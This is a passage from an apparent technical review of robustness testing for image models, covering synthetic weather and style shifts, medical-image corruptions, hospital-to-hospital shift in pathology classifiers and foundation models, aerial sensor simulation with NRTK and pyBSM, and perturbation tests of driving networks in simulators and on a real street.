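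In one test of realism, Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on equal parts ImageNet photographs and generated pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real artworks and other renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. This supports the realism of the style shifts, which they had largely modelled on ImageNet-R, but provides little evidence about the weather shifts.

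For weather, they used OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs that includes 500 taken in snow, rain, fog or other bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training images, generated matching pictures for its ten object types, and tested the network on both sets. On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed around 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at scale 2. On the real photographs, accuracy was 68.4%, lower than on the generated pictures at any scale up to 3.

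Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other faults in the real photographs, such as noise, low resolution and partly hidden objects. This is plausible, and their examples include such pictures. But the generated weather may also be too mild or too tidy, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, accuracy was much higher in generated snow than on real winter photographs, so the sliders are better suited to comparing how quickly two models fail as conditions get worse than to predicting accuracy on real photographs.

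## Medical images: differences between hospitals and scanners

In DeepBench's medical task, a classifier only has to identify what kind of scan an image shows. A classifier that supports a diagnosis has to find small differences between images of the same kind, and much of the variation between those images comes from the laboratory or machine that produced them. ImageNet-C includes snow and frost, which don't occur in CT scans, but has no equivalent for several faults that do occur in medical images.

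A laboratory makes a tissue slide by cutting a thin slice of tissue and staining it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner then photographs the slide, sometimes slightly out of focus. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to disease. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows matched samples from Camelyon, a Dutch collection of lymph node slides, in which tissue from Utrecht is markedly more purple than tissue from Nijmegen.

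CT scanners count X-ray photons, so their images contain photon noise, which depends on the radiation dose. With a quarter of the dose, the noise doubles relative to the signal. In ultrasound, echoes from many tiny structures interfere and produce a grainy pattern called speckle. Simulations usually multiply the signal by random noise $n$:

$$x'=x\,(1+n)$$

If $n$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, a bright area of 0.8 has a noise level of 0.16 and a dark area of 0.1 has a noise level of 0.02. MRI has Rician noise, which arises when the scanner combines two noisy measurements into one brightness value:

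$$x'=\sqrt{(x+n_1)^2+n_2^2}$$

Rician noise in MRI turns black areas grey, because where the true signal is zero, the measured brightness averages about 1.25 times the noise level. Gaussian noise, before clipping, would leave the average brightness of these areas unchanged. *RobustMedSAM* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, matches the noise to the type of scan, testing ultrasound with speckle, MRI with Rician noise and CT with photon noise.

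### MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies the same idea to classification. It takes 12 public collections covering nine kinds of medical image, all at 224 × 224 pixels, and chooses corruptions for each from the literature on its typical faults. As in ImageNet-C, every corruption has five severities. The table shows four of the groups. All images also get JPEG compression and pixelation.

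| Images | Noise | Blur | Brightness and colour | Specific faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, blood cells | None | Defocus, motion | Brightness, contrast, saturation | Stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest X-rays, abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Brightness, contrast | Gamma correction |
| Skin photographs | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Brightness, contrast | Black corners, printed characters |
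| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | Brightness, lower contrast | None |

These corruptions match real differences between medical images more closely than ImageNet-C's match those between ordinary photos, but still only roughly. CT images get the same four kinds of noise as chest X-rays, and only one of them, shot noise, depends on the photon count. None of the corruptions for tissue slides changes the strength of one dye relative to the other, although staining is a major difference between laboratories.

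Di Salvo and colleagues fine-tuned five networks on each collection and tested them on the corrupted images. They used balanced accuracy, as in DeepBench. The table gives averages over the 12 collections, with AlexNet as the baseline for the two error scores.

| Network | Clean balanced accuracy (%) | Corrupted (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100 | 100 |
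| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

ViT-B/16 lost 7 points to corruption, and the other networks lost 15 to 20. ResNet-50 made more errors than AlexNet, although it made far fewer on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the size of the training sets matters, since the smallest has only 546 images. A developer who picked a network by its ImageNet-C score could have chosen poorly for these images. The relative scores should be read with the same caution as DeepBench's because they average many ratios. For example, VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet overall, yet its relative error is 114.

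They also used the corruptions to augment the training data for a ResNet-18. The score here is the AUC, the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50.

| Training images | Average AUC on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 84.1 |
| RandAugment (generic changes) | 88.0 |
| Medical corruptions, without the family used in the test | 88.1 |
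| All medical corruptions | 93.3 |

More than half of the paper's 9.2-point gain disappears when the network has not trained on the family of corruptions in the test, for instance when it trains on blur and colour changes and is tested on noise. The remaining gain is practically the same as that from RandAugment, which uses no medical knowledge, although the paper presents the full gain as evidence for using such knowledge in augmentation. For skin images the gain fell from 16.3 points to 6.8, and for a collection of kidney cell images from 9.3 to 0.9. These drops agree with Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most against corruptions that resemble it. A developer who knows which faults a scanner produces should still train on them, but can't count on that training to protect against other faults.

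*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticizes MedMNIST-C for relying on low-resolution images. Its own benchmark, MediMeta-C, uses larger images but applies seven general corruptions, such as impulse noise and zoom blur, which match each kind of scan less closely than those in MedMNIST-C. Neither benchmark includes the changes that come with moving a classifier to another hospital.

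### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real distribution shifts, includes one for shifts between hospitals. Its Camelyon17 data set consists of about 450,000 patches from 50 lymph node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier has to decide whether the central 32 × 32 pixels of each 96 × 96 pixel patch contain any tumour, as they do in half of the patches.

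The classifier trains on 302,436 patches from three hospitals. WILDS uses a fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training. It uses a fifth for the final test because that hospital's patches looked the most different, so the result describes a difficult change of hospital rather than a typical one. Additional patches from the training hospitals show how well the classifier does on familiar slides.

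| DenseNet-121 trained from scratch | Training hospitals (%) | Fourth hospital (%) | Fifth hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS, 2020, average of ten runs | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Repeat in 2026, one trained network | 96.6 | 78.7 | 67.3 |

The second row comes from *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), which used the same procedure but chose its network using only the training hospitals. In both cases, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points at the fifth hospital, where random guessing would be 50% accurate.

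The ten runs in the first row differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training images, yet accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 9 points, so a single run cannot show that one method beats another. *WILDS* asks researchers to report ten runs. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found an even wider spread across many kinds of model trained on the same data. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one.

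To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to read, WILDS moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the loss comes from the classifier's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. Adding a slide is also the least expensive remedy for a developer, since a pathologist has to annotate only one, but it is not dependable, because the standard deviation between runs was still 9.8 points.

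Three general methods that use the hospital labels to make a network less dependent on its training hospitals scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, no better than ordinary training. Methods that target staining directly do much better. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) alters the simulated stain of the training images, searching for the changes that mislead the network most. Over five runs it reached 93.9% at the fifth hospital, with a spread of 1.6 points. Random stain changes reached 80.4% to 88.4%, with spreads of about 7 points. The comparison with 70.3% is approximate because the paper describes its score as an average over slides, while *WILDS* averages over patches. However, the averaging is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

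Staining therefore explains much of the fall, though probably not all of it. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) notes that the hospitals also see patients at different stages of cancer, which changes the shape of the cells. All these results rest on ten slides per hospital. The test set has 85,054 patches, but they are far from independent, because patches from one slide share a patient and a staining.

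### Predicting the hospital from the image

Before training a diagnostic model, a developer can look for hospital differences by training a simple classifier to predict the hospital from features of each image, such as its average colour or its embedding from a general-purpose network. If five hospitals contribute equal numbers of images, guessing is right 20% of the time, and accuracy well above that means the images carry a hospital signature. The test images have to come from slides the classifier has not seen, because it could otherwise recognise the slide instead of the hospital. The developer should also compare images with the same diagnosis, or differences between the patients will count as a signature.

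Like the noise in the toucan photographs, a hospital signature does harm when it correlates with the label, here the diagnosis. Suppose a cancer centre and a general hospital each supply half of the training patches, and tumours appear in 80% of the cancer centre's patches and 20% of the general hospital's. A model that labels every patch from the cancer centre as tumour and every other patch as normal is right 80% of the time without using any information about the cells. At a third hospital, whose stain resembles the cancer centre's but where only 20% of patches show tumours, the model would label every patch as tumour and be right 20% of the time.

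Public data sets contain correlations of this kind. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public sources of tissue slides, gives each contributing site a code. As *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains, each code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the code's signature can infer the cancer type. Equal class sizes don't remove the problem. Every hospital in the WILDS version of Camelyon17 has as many tumour patches as normal ones, but *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* found that the two classes differ in average colour at the training hospitals. A network can partly separate them with a colour threshold that may fail at other hospitals.

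### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Since about 2023, developers have increasingly built classifiers on pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images. The foundation model turns an image patch into an embedding, and a small classifier trained on these embeddings makes the diagnosis. Such broad pretraining could plausibly remove the hospital signature.

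de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this with ten models on 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. From the embeddings of Phikon-v2, a simple linear classifier predicted the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. For UNI2-h the figures were 96.0% and 75.4%.

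An embedding can contain information about which medical centre an image came from and still be useful, if the classifier built on it ignores that information. De Jong and colleagues tested this with a classifier that gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, they examined the neighbours that led to each wrong answer. If the centre made no difference, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. With Phikon-v2 embeddings, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre.

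They also proposed a robustness index. Sort each patch's neighbours by whether they share its class and its hospital, and let $SS$ be the number that share both, $SO$ the number with the same class from another hospital, and $OS$ the number with another class from the same hospital. The 2025 index and its successor are

$$R=\frac{SS+SO}{SS+OS},\qquad RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

If 40 of 100 neighbours share both the class and the hospital, 15 share only the class and 35 share only the hospital, $R$ is $55/75=0.73$ and $RI$ is $15/50=0.30$. Biology and hospital have equal influence when $R$ is 1 or $RI$ is 0.5. $RI$, the newer index, is cleaner because neighbours that share both, such as patches from the same slide, pull $R$ towards 1 but don't affect $RI$.

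The newer index comes from PathoROB, a benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. Its journal article appeared in June 2026. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that built the benchmark with the company Aignostics and other partners, reports that all 20 foundation models had robustness deficits and that a patch's hospital could be predicted from their embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

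*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the results. The index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for hospital differences reduced the loss of accuracy between centres but did not eliminate it.

Newer models and methods score better. *Atlas 2* (2026) claims the most robust pathology models so far, but Aignostics developed both Atlas 2 and, with its partners, the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* adapts existing models using a public set of tissue samples that laboratories stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, giving pictures of the same spot under 91 conditions. Small LoRA adapters are trained to give pictures of the same spot similar embeddings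 and pictures of different spots dissimilar ones.

| Model | 2025 index $R$ | PathoROB index $RI$ | $RI$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

The gains in the last column are somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the PathoROB index to decide which version of each adapter to keep. Although the index rose sharply, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, averaged over PathoROB's three data sets, changed by only −0.5 to +0.3 percentage points. A higher index may matter more when the hospital correlates with the diagnosis, which PathoROB's balanced data sets largely avoid. On a separate collection with 38 classification tasks, the average AUC rose for all seven models tested. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*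 (2026) also improved ten models with another procedure, but its training method was still undisclosed in September 2026, so nobody else can repeat it.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested models on rare soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. It found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, especially after training on a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the less favourable finding above, because a controlled experiment changes the stain but not the patients, so the classifier has no correlation between hospital and disease to exploit.

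### Corruption scores as a forecast

Most corruption tests would probably not have warned the developer of the Camelyon17 classifier, because they do not include the relevant change. For example, *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) tested four small networks, each with under a million parameters and trained on 50 images per class. The images came from seven MedMNIST collections, but the corruptions were generic: Gaussian noise, blur, changes of brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and blanked-out regions. The paper did not test speckle on ultrasound images or stain changes on tissue slides.

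Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's own network, ZACH-ViT, kept 92% of its clean score under corruption, but that score was already low on retinal scans. There, its macro-F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that weights all classes equally, fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Another network, ABMIL, kept 96%, partly because it started lower on most collections. The researchers say that such a test cannot replace validation on external data.

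Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, come closer to comparing noise with domain-specific perturbations. They tested twelve pathology foundation models with eleven perturbations, including stain changes, and searched within set limits for the most damaging version of each. Noise, brightness and compression lowered average AUC the most, to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, about the level of guessing. Stain and colour changes left it at 0.6 to 0.75.

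Yajnik and colleagues then ran a second test on unaltered images. They grouped similar patches by their embeddings and tested each classifier on a group unlike those it had trained on. The AUC fell by an average of 0.02 on one data set and 0.23 on another. They added this test because they think perturbations do not capture differences in scanners, staining and patients between sites. However, it is only a substitute for testing on images from a new hospital, since the groups may differ in tissue type rather than origin.

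A model chosen for its scores under simulated perturbations can still be among those most affected by which hospital an image comes from. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the best models under simulated perturbations, but it ranks 21st of 23 on PathoROB. Virchow2 does well on both. The comparison is indirect, because the PathoROB index describes neighbours in the embedding space, not diagnostic accuracy.

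Stain augmentation, however, improves accuracy on Camelyon17 at a hospital not seen in training. This suggests that simulated stain changes resemble the real differences between hospitals, so testing with them might also help predict accuracy at a new hospital. Checking this would require scoring many classifiers on simulated stain changes and comparing their ranking with their accuracy at several unseen hospitals. No such comparison appears to have been published. The case for using corruption scores to predict accuracy at new hospitals is therefore weak, and for generic corruptions the little available evidence is against it.

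Simulations are better suited to finding the cause of a failure. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate stains that match measured reference conditions, so a tester can link a loss of accuracy to a specific property of the stain. To estimate accuracy at a new hospital, a developer still needs labelled slides from more than one hospital outside the training set, because accuracy can differ between them. In *WILDS*, it was 85% at the fourth hospital and 70% at the fifth.

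## Aerial and road images: simulating the optics, sensor and weather

Two aerial cameras differ mostly in a few physical quantities, such as focal length and pixel size, so a program can estimate how a scene photographed by one would look through the other. By contrast, researchers have to measure differences in tissue stain laboratory by laboratory.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is open-source software for this purpose. According to Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026), the company developed it under a US defence programme for AI testing infrastructure, for engineers who have to check a model without seeing its training data. NRTK simulates the optics with pyBSM, a library that models how a particular lens, sensor and atmosphere form an image.

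This approach was in use before the toolkit existed. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) ran a large set of overhead images through a sensor model and measured how well neural networks performed on the resulting images, so that designers could choose a camera to suit the network that would process its images.

### How many pixels a car covers

The ground resolution of an aerial camera is the width of ground that one pixel covers. If $H$ is the distance to the ground, $p$ the width of a pixel on the sensor and $F$ the focal length, similar triangles give

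$$\text{ground resolution}=\frac{H\,p}{F}$$

At 2,000 m, with 4-micrometre pixels and a 100 mm lens, each pixel covers $2000\cdot0.000004/0.1=0.08$ m of ground, or 8 cm, so a car 4.5 m long spans about 56 pixels. With a 50 mm lens, each pixel covers 16 cm and the car spans about 28 pixels.

The aperture affects blur and noise but not the size of the car in pixels. Even a perfect lens spreads a point of light into a small spot. On the ground, the spot's radius is $1.22\,\lambda H/D$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ the diameter of the aperture. The table starts from a 25 mm aperture and green light, keeps the exposure time constant, and changes one quantity at a time.

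| Change | Ground resolution | Car length (pixels) | Light per pixel | Spot radius (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 cm | 56 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Focal length 50 mm | 16 cm | 28 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Pixels 8 micrometres wide | 16 cm | 28 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Altitude 4,000 m | 16 cm | 28 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Aperture 12.5 mm | 8 cm | 56 | ¼ | 1.3 |

The shorter lens, the larger pixels and the higher flight each halve the car's length in pixels. The shorter lens and the larger pixels also collect four times the light per pixel, which halves the photon noise relative to the signal. Flying higher doesn't increase the light per pixel, and it puts more haze between the camera and the car. A test that only shrinks the photograph does not simulate these differences in noise and haze.

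If the camera is angled sideways, $H$ is the distance along the line of sight. For a point 2,000 m away horizontally, that distance is 2,828 m, and each pixel covers 11 cm across the line of sight.

### One drone photograph through the simulator

pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* lists three inputs: the sensor, the scenario (altitude, speed, atmosphere) and a reference image with known ground resolution. For many public photographs nobody has published these details. NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* shows how an engineer can estimate them for a street scene from VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures.

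The people in the photograph are 58 pixels tall on average. If a typical person is 1.7 m tall, each pixel covers $1.7/58=0.029$ m, or 2.9 cm. The demonstration assumes an altitude of 75 m, and a pyBSM function then returns a camera that fits this altitude and pixel size.

Many cameras would fit a given altitude and ground resolution, which determine only the ratio of pixel width to focal length. For example, 4-micrometre pixels behind a 10 mm lens match as well as 8-micrometre pixels behind a 20 mm lens. Other values, such as the light lost in the lens and the camera's vibration, are guesses, according to comments in the demonstration's code.

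To simulate the street as seen through the 100 mm lens from 2,000 m, the program first reduces the contrast to mimic haze, then adds the blur from the lens, vibration and motion. Resampling from 2.9 to 8 cm per pixel shrinks a car from about 154 pixels to 56, and a person from 58 to 21. Finally, the program converts brightness into electron counts, adds the sensor's noise and rounds the result to the available brightness levels. Albedo's *How to Properly Simulate 10 cm Satellite Imagery* follows the same order of blur, resampling and sensor response, starting from 5 cm aerial images.

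The simulation cannot change the viewpoint. A camera directly overhead would show the people as heads and shoulders, but the simulated picture still shows them standing, only smaller. The simulation also cannot restore detail, so it can only imitate cameras that are worse than the original.

The demonstration varies pixel width from 1 to 100 micrometres and bit depth from 1 to 16. Four bits store 16 brightness levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and rounding to them adds an error of about 5 grey levels. The source photograph is a JPEG with 8 bits per colour, so settings above 8 bits cannot show what a better sensor would have recorded.

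### Wrong assumptions about the original camera

An error in the ground resolution changes the scale of the simulated image by the same factor. For example, a car spans about 112 pixels in a photograph where each pixel covers 4 cm. If the engineer enters 2 cm by mistake and asks for a camera with 8 cm per pixel, the program shrinks the picture fourfold instead of twofold. The car is then 28 pixels long instead of 56, as if the lens had half the intended focal length. A poor score might lead the engineer to reject a lens that is good enough.

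Estimating resolution from people's height can cause the opposite error. If the drone's camera points 45 degrees downwards, a standing person is foreshortened to about 1.2 m. The person's 58 pixels then cover that length, so the true resolution is 2.1 cm per pixel and the estimate of 2.9 cm is 41% too high. The program would shrink the picture too little, and the test would overstate the model's performance.

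Existing blur also matters. pyBSM treats the reference image as nearly ideal and requires it to be better than the view to be simulated. If both blurs are roughly Gaussian, their widths combine like the sides of a right triangle. For a new camera with a blur of 12 cm on the ground and a reference image that already has 5 or 9 cm, the totals are

$$\sqrt{12^2+5^2}=13\text{ cm},\qquad \sqrt{12^2+9^2}=15\text{ cm}$$

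The first result is 8% too blurred and the second 25%. The assumption is therefore nearly harmless only when the reference image is much sharper than the target. Noise already in the reference image similarly makes the result too noisy. Yoshimura and colleagues corrected for this in their raw images by adding only the missing noise.

### A sweep through haze and raindrops

A parameter sweep raises one setting in steps and records the model's score at each. RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, ran two sweeps on the same VisDrone photograph, using a small YOLO11 object detector rather than a classifier. The detector found 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle in the clean picture. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if the detector finds the same objects in the altered picture and 0 if it finds none of them.

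For haze, they tested 30 settings between 0 and 2.7. The score fell almost linearly and reached zero at about 2.5. At about 1.0 the detector already missed small and distant objects, and above 1.5 they recommend countermeasures or further training. For water drops on the lens, they tested 15 settings from 0 to 275 drops. The score fell less evenly because the position of the drops mattered as much as their number, so they advise repeating the test with several random arrangements.

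RichardWebster and Veenhuis acknowledge that one photograph is enough to demonstrate the method but not to rate a detector. The score averages over the four types of object, so losing the single motorcycle lowers it as much as losing all 15 cars. The test treats the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer, so it measures consistency, much as flip probability does, and the score falls even if haze removes a false detection.

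The haze setting is hard to relate to weather. In the standard model of haze, a pixel of brightness $x$ at distance $d$ becomes

$$x'=x\,e^{-\beta d}+w\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the density of the haze and $w$ its brightness. Unlike the fog in ImageNet-C, this haze hides distant objects more than near ones. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which only 5% of the light gets through, which is about $3/\beta$.

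RichardWebster and Veenhuis used a simple gradient from the bottom of the picture to the horizon instead of measured distances. If the haze setting is the value of $\beta d$ at the horizon, a setting of 1.5 means a visibility of 1 km when the horizon is 500 m away and 10 km when it is 5 km away. An operator would need real distances to compare the limit of 1.5 with a weather report.

NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* advises testers to keep such settings within the range expected in use, and to decide before the test how large a loss matters. A two-point drop might be acceptable for counting vehicles but not for identifying threats.

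### What the developers have verified

According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, as of February 2026 the developers had verified that the code performs its calculations correctly, gives the same output for the same random seed, rejects impossible settings and works with other test tools, including DataEval. Comparison with real degraded images, benchmarking on real data and independent validation were still in progress.

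The verified items concern only the software, which can be free of errors and still produce unrealistic haze. The items concerning how closely the simulated effects match real ones are unfinished. The developers call the perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative" and consider them unsuitable for regulatory certification, for precise predictions of real performance, or as the only validation of a model.

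One planned check would test realism directly by comparing simulated distance with real distance in long-range video of people. Another examines whether stronger perturbations change a network's embeddings steadily. This helps detect reversed severities like those found in ImageNet-C, but it does not show realism, because a distortion can grow smoothly without resembling any real camera's. Some of the evidence comes from non-public maritime and overhead images, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

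### Driving in two simulators

A detector handles each photograph separately. In a driving system, a steering error changes the car's path and therefore the images the camera records next, so errors can build up or cancel out. A test that includes this feedback is a closed-loop test.

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected perturbations from the literature and kept 32 that left the road recognisable. Their software, PerturbationDrive, alters each camera frame before the driving network receives it. They trained one version of DAVE-2, a small network that turns an image directly into steering and throttle, in each of two simulators. Udacity simulates a car with wheel friction, and Donkey Car simulates a small radio-controlled car.

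Each perturbation was tested in 50 runs per simulator, on ten roads at five strengths. A run failed if the car left the road or ran out of time. Without perturbations, both networks completed all ten roads. The published failures add up to 426 of 1,650 runs in Udacity and 244 of 1,650 in Donkey Car, counting increased and decreased saturation as separate perturbations.

They also tested single images with SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car. Its score, the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 0.66 on clean images.

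| Perturbation | Overlap on single images | Failures in Udacity (of 50) | Failures in Donkey Car (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 2 | 0 |
| False colour | 0.50 | 38 | 9 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 23 | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 17 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 35 | 2 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 5 | 24 |

Impulse noise did the most harm to single images and almost none to driving, while snow did the reverse in Udacity. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, so this contrast does not show that single-image scores fail to predict driving. Snow caused 35 failures in one simulator and two in the other, so a result from one simulator may not hold even in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this difference to the simulated cars' different dynamics, but the networks were also trained separately, which may have contributed.

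Further training on perturbed images helped the network in simulated weather it had not seen. Successful runs rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The table lists seven failures before the training and two after it, and the other rows imply that there were 14 roads.

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a newer version of the software but reports no new failure counts. The new version adds rain and snow that move consistently from frame to frame, and support for a third simulator, CARLA. Three people independently judged when they could no longer choose a driving action from the picture, and their judgments set the strongest level of each fixed effect. This keeps the task possible for a person, but the levels, like the severities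 in ImageNet-C, are not tied to measured weather.

The software can also search for the combinations of road and perturbation most likely to cause a failure. The search uses a ranking of perturbations based on 2,450 simulated scenarios in Udacity and Donkey Car. Results from those two simulators differed so much that the ranking may not apply well to another car.

### A real car on one street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, took the method to a public road. They fitted a Volkswagen Passat with a steering network modelled on DAVE-2 and drove it at 20 km/h on a 450 m street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The network had trained on 292,000 images from the same street. A computer in the car altered the live camera images before the network received them. (A second part of the study perturbed laser scans.)

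Five of the 41 listed camera perturbations, including fog and falling rain, took too long to compute for live driving. Testing of each of the other 36 started at the highest strength and moved down one level only after a failure. In the published results, 15 of these perturbations caused 36 failed runs. The car steered too erratically to start properly in 12 of those runs, turned too sharply in 12, did not turn sharply enough in five and collided with something in seven. The other 21 perturbations caused no failure at full strength.

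Before the driving test, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied each perturbation to a recording of 3,840 images and measured how much it changed the network's steering. This single-image test used the same network as the driving test. The table gives the average squared change in steering angle.

| Perturbation | Steering change on recorded images | Strengths at which the car failed |
|---|---|---|
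| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | None |
| Histogram equalization | 0.65 | None |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 3 to 5 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | 3 to 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | None |

Small steering changes can be harmful if they are all in the same direction. At 20 km/h, a car that heads 2 degrees off course for three seconds moves about 0.6 m sideways, which may be enough to hit a parked car. Larger changes that alternate between left and right may only make the ride unsteady. With histogram equalization, for example, the car reached the end despite steering less steadily than in any other completed run.

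The rank correlation between steering change and failure was 0.56. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that recorded images offer only limited guidance, and add that none of the five worst settings on recorded images were among the five worst on the road. The second point is weak because the published outcomes suggest one run per setting. Each failure rate can then only be 0 or 1, and 36 settings tie for worst, so any choice of five among them is arbitrary. A yes-or-no outcome also limits the correlation. With equal numbers of failures and successes, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.87.

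Steering changes on the recorded images predicted failures well at the extremes but poorly in between. The six drivable perturbations with the largest average steering change each caused failures at three or more strengths, and the eight with an average below 0.10 caused none. A developer could use recorded images to find the clearest dangers and focus road tests on the middle group.

### Simulated and real conditions

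The road study did not include a simulator, so it cannot show whether one would have predicted the car's failures. A rough comparison with the 2025 results shows only partial agreement. False colour caused many failures in Udacity and stopped the real car at three strengths. Snow caused 35 of 50 runs to fail in Udacity but caused no failure on the street at full strength, although the separate snowflake effect did. JPEG compression caused only one failed run in Donkey Car but caused failures at three strengths on the street. The networks, roads and vehicles all differed, so these mismatches cannot be attributed to a single cause.

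The study allows a closer comparison between simulated and real disturbances for the same network and car. Real sun glare caused a collision in all three runs, consistent with the failures under simulated glare. Real raindrops also made all three runs fail, after 35 to 61% of the route, although simulated raindrops at full strength had caused no failure. The simulated drops may have been too mild, but the route could also explain the difference, because the real-rain runs covered the full street and the simulated-rain runs covered a shorter part with fewer curves.

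Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the network further on its original images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. They tested the original and retrained networks on three drives each in every condition.

| Condition | Original network (completed runs) | Further trained network (completed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
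| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, completed runs rose from one of 12 to all 12, even though the simulated effects were simple and did not closely match real mud or rain. The test covered only one car on one street. The perturbed copies may not explain all of the improvement, because the study had no control network with the same amount of extra training on unaltered images, and the further trained network also drove slightly more accurately in normal conditions.
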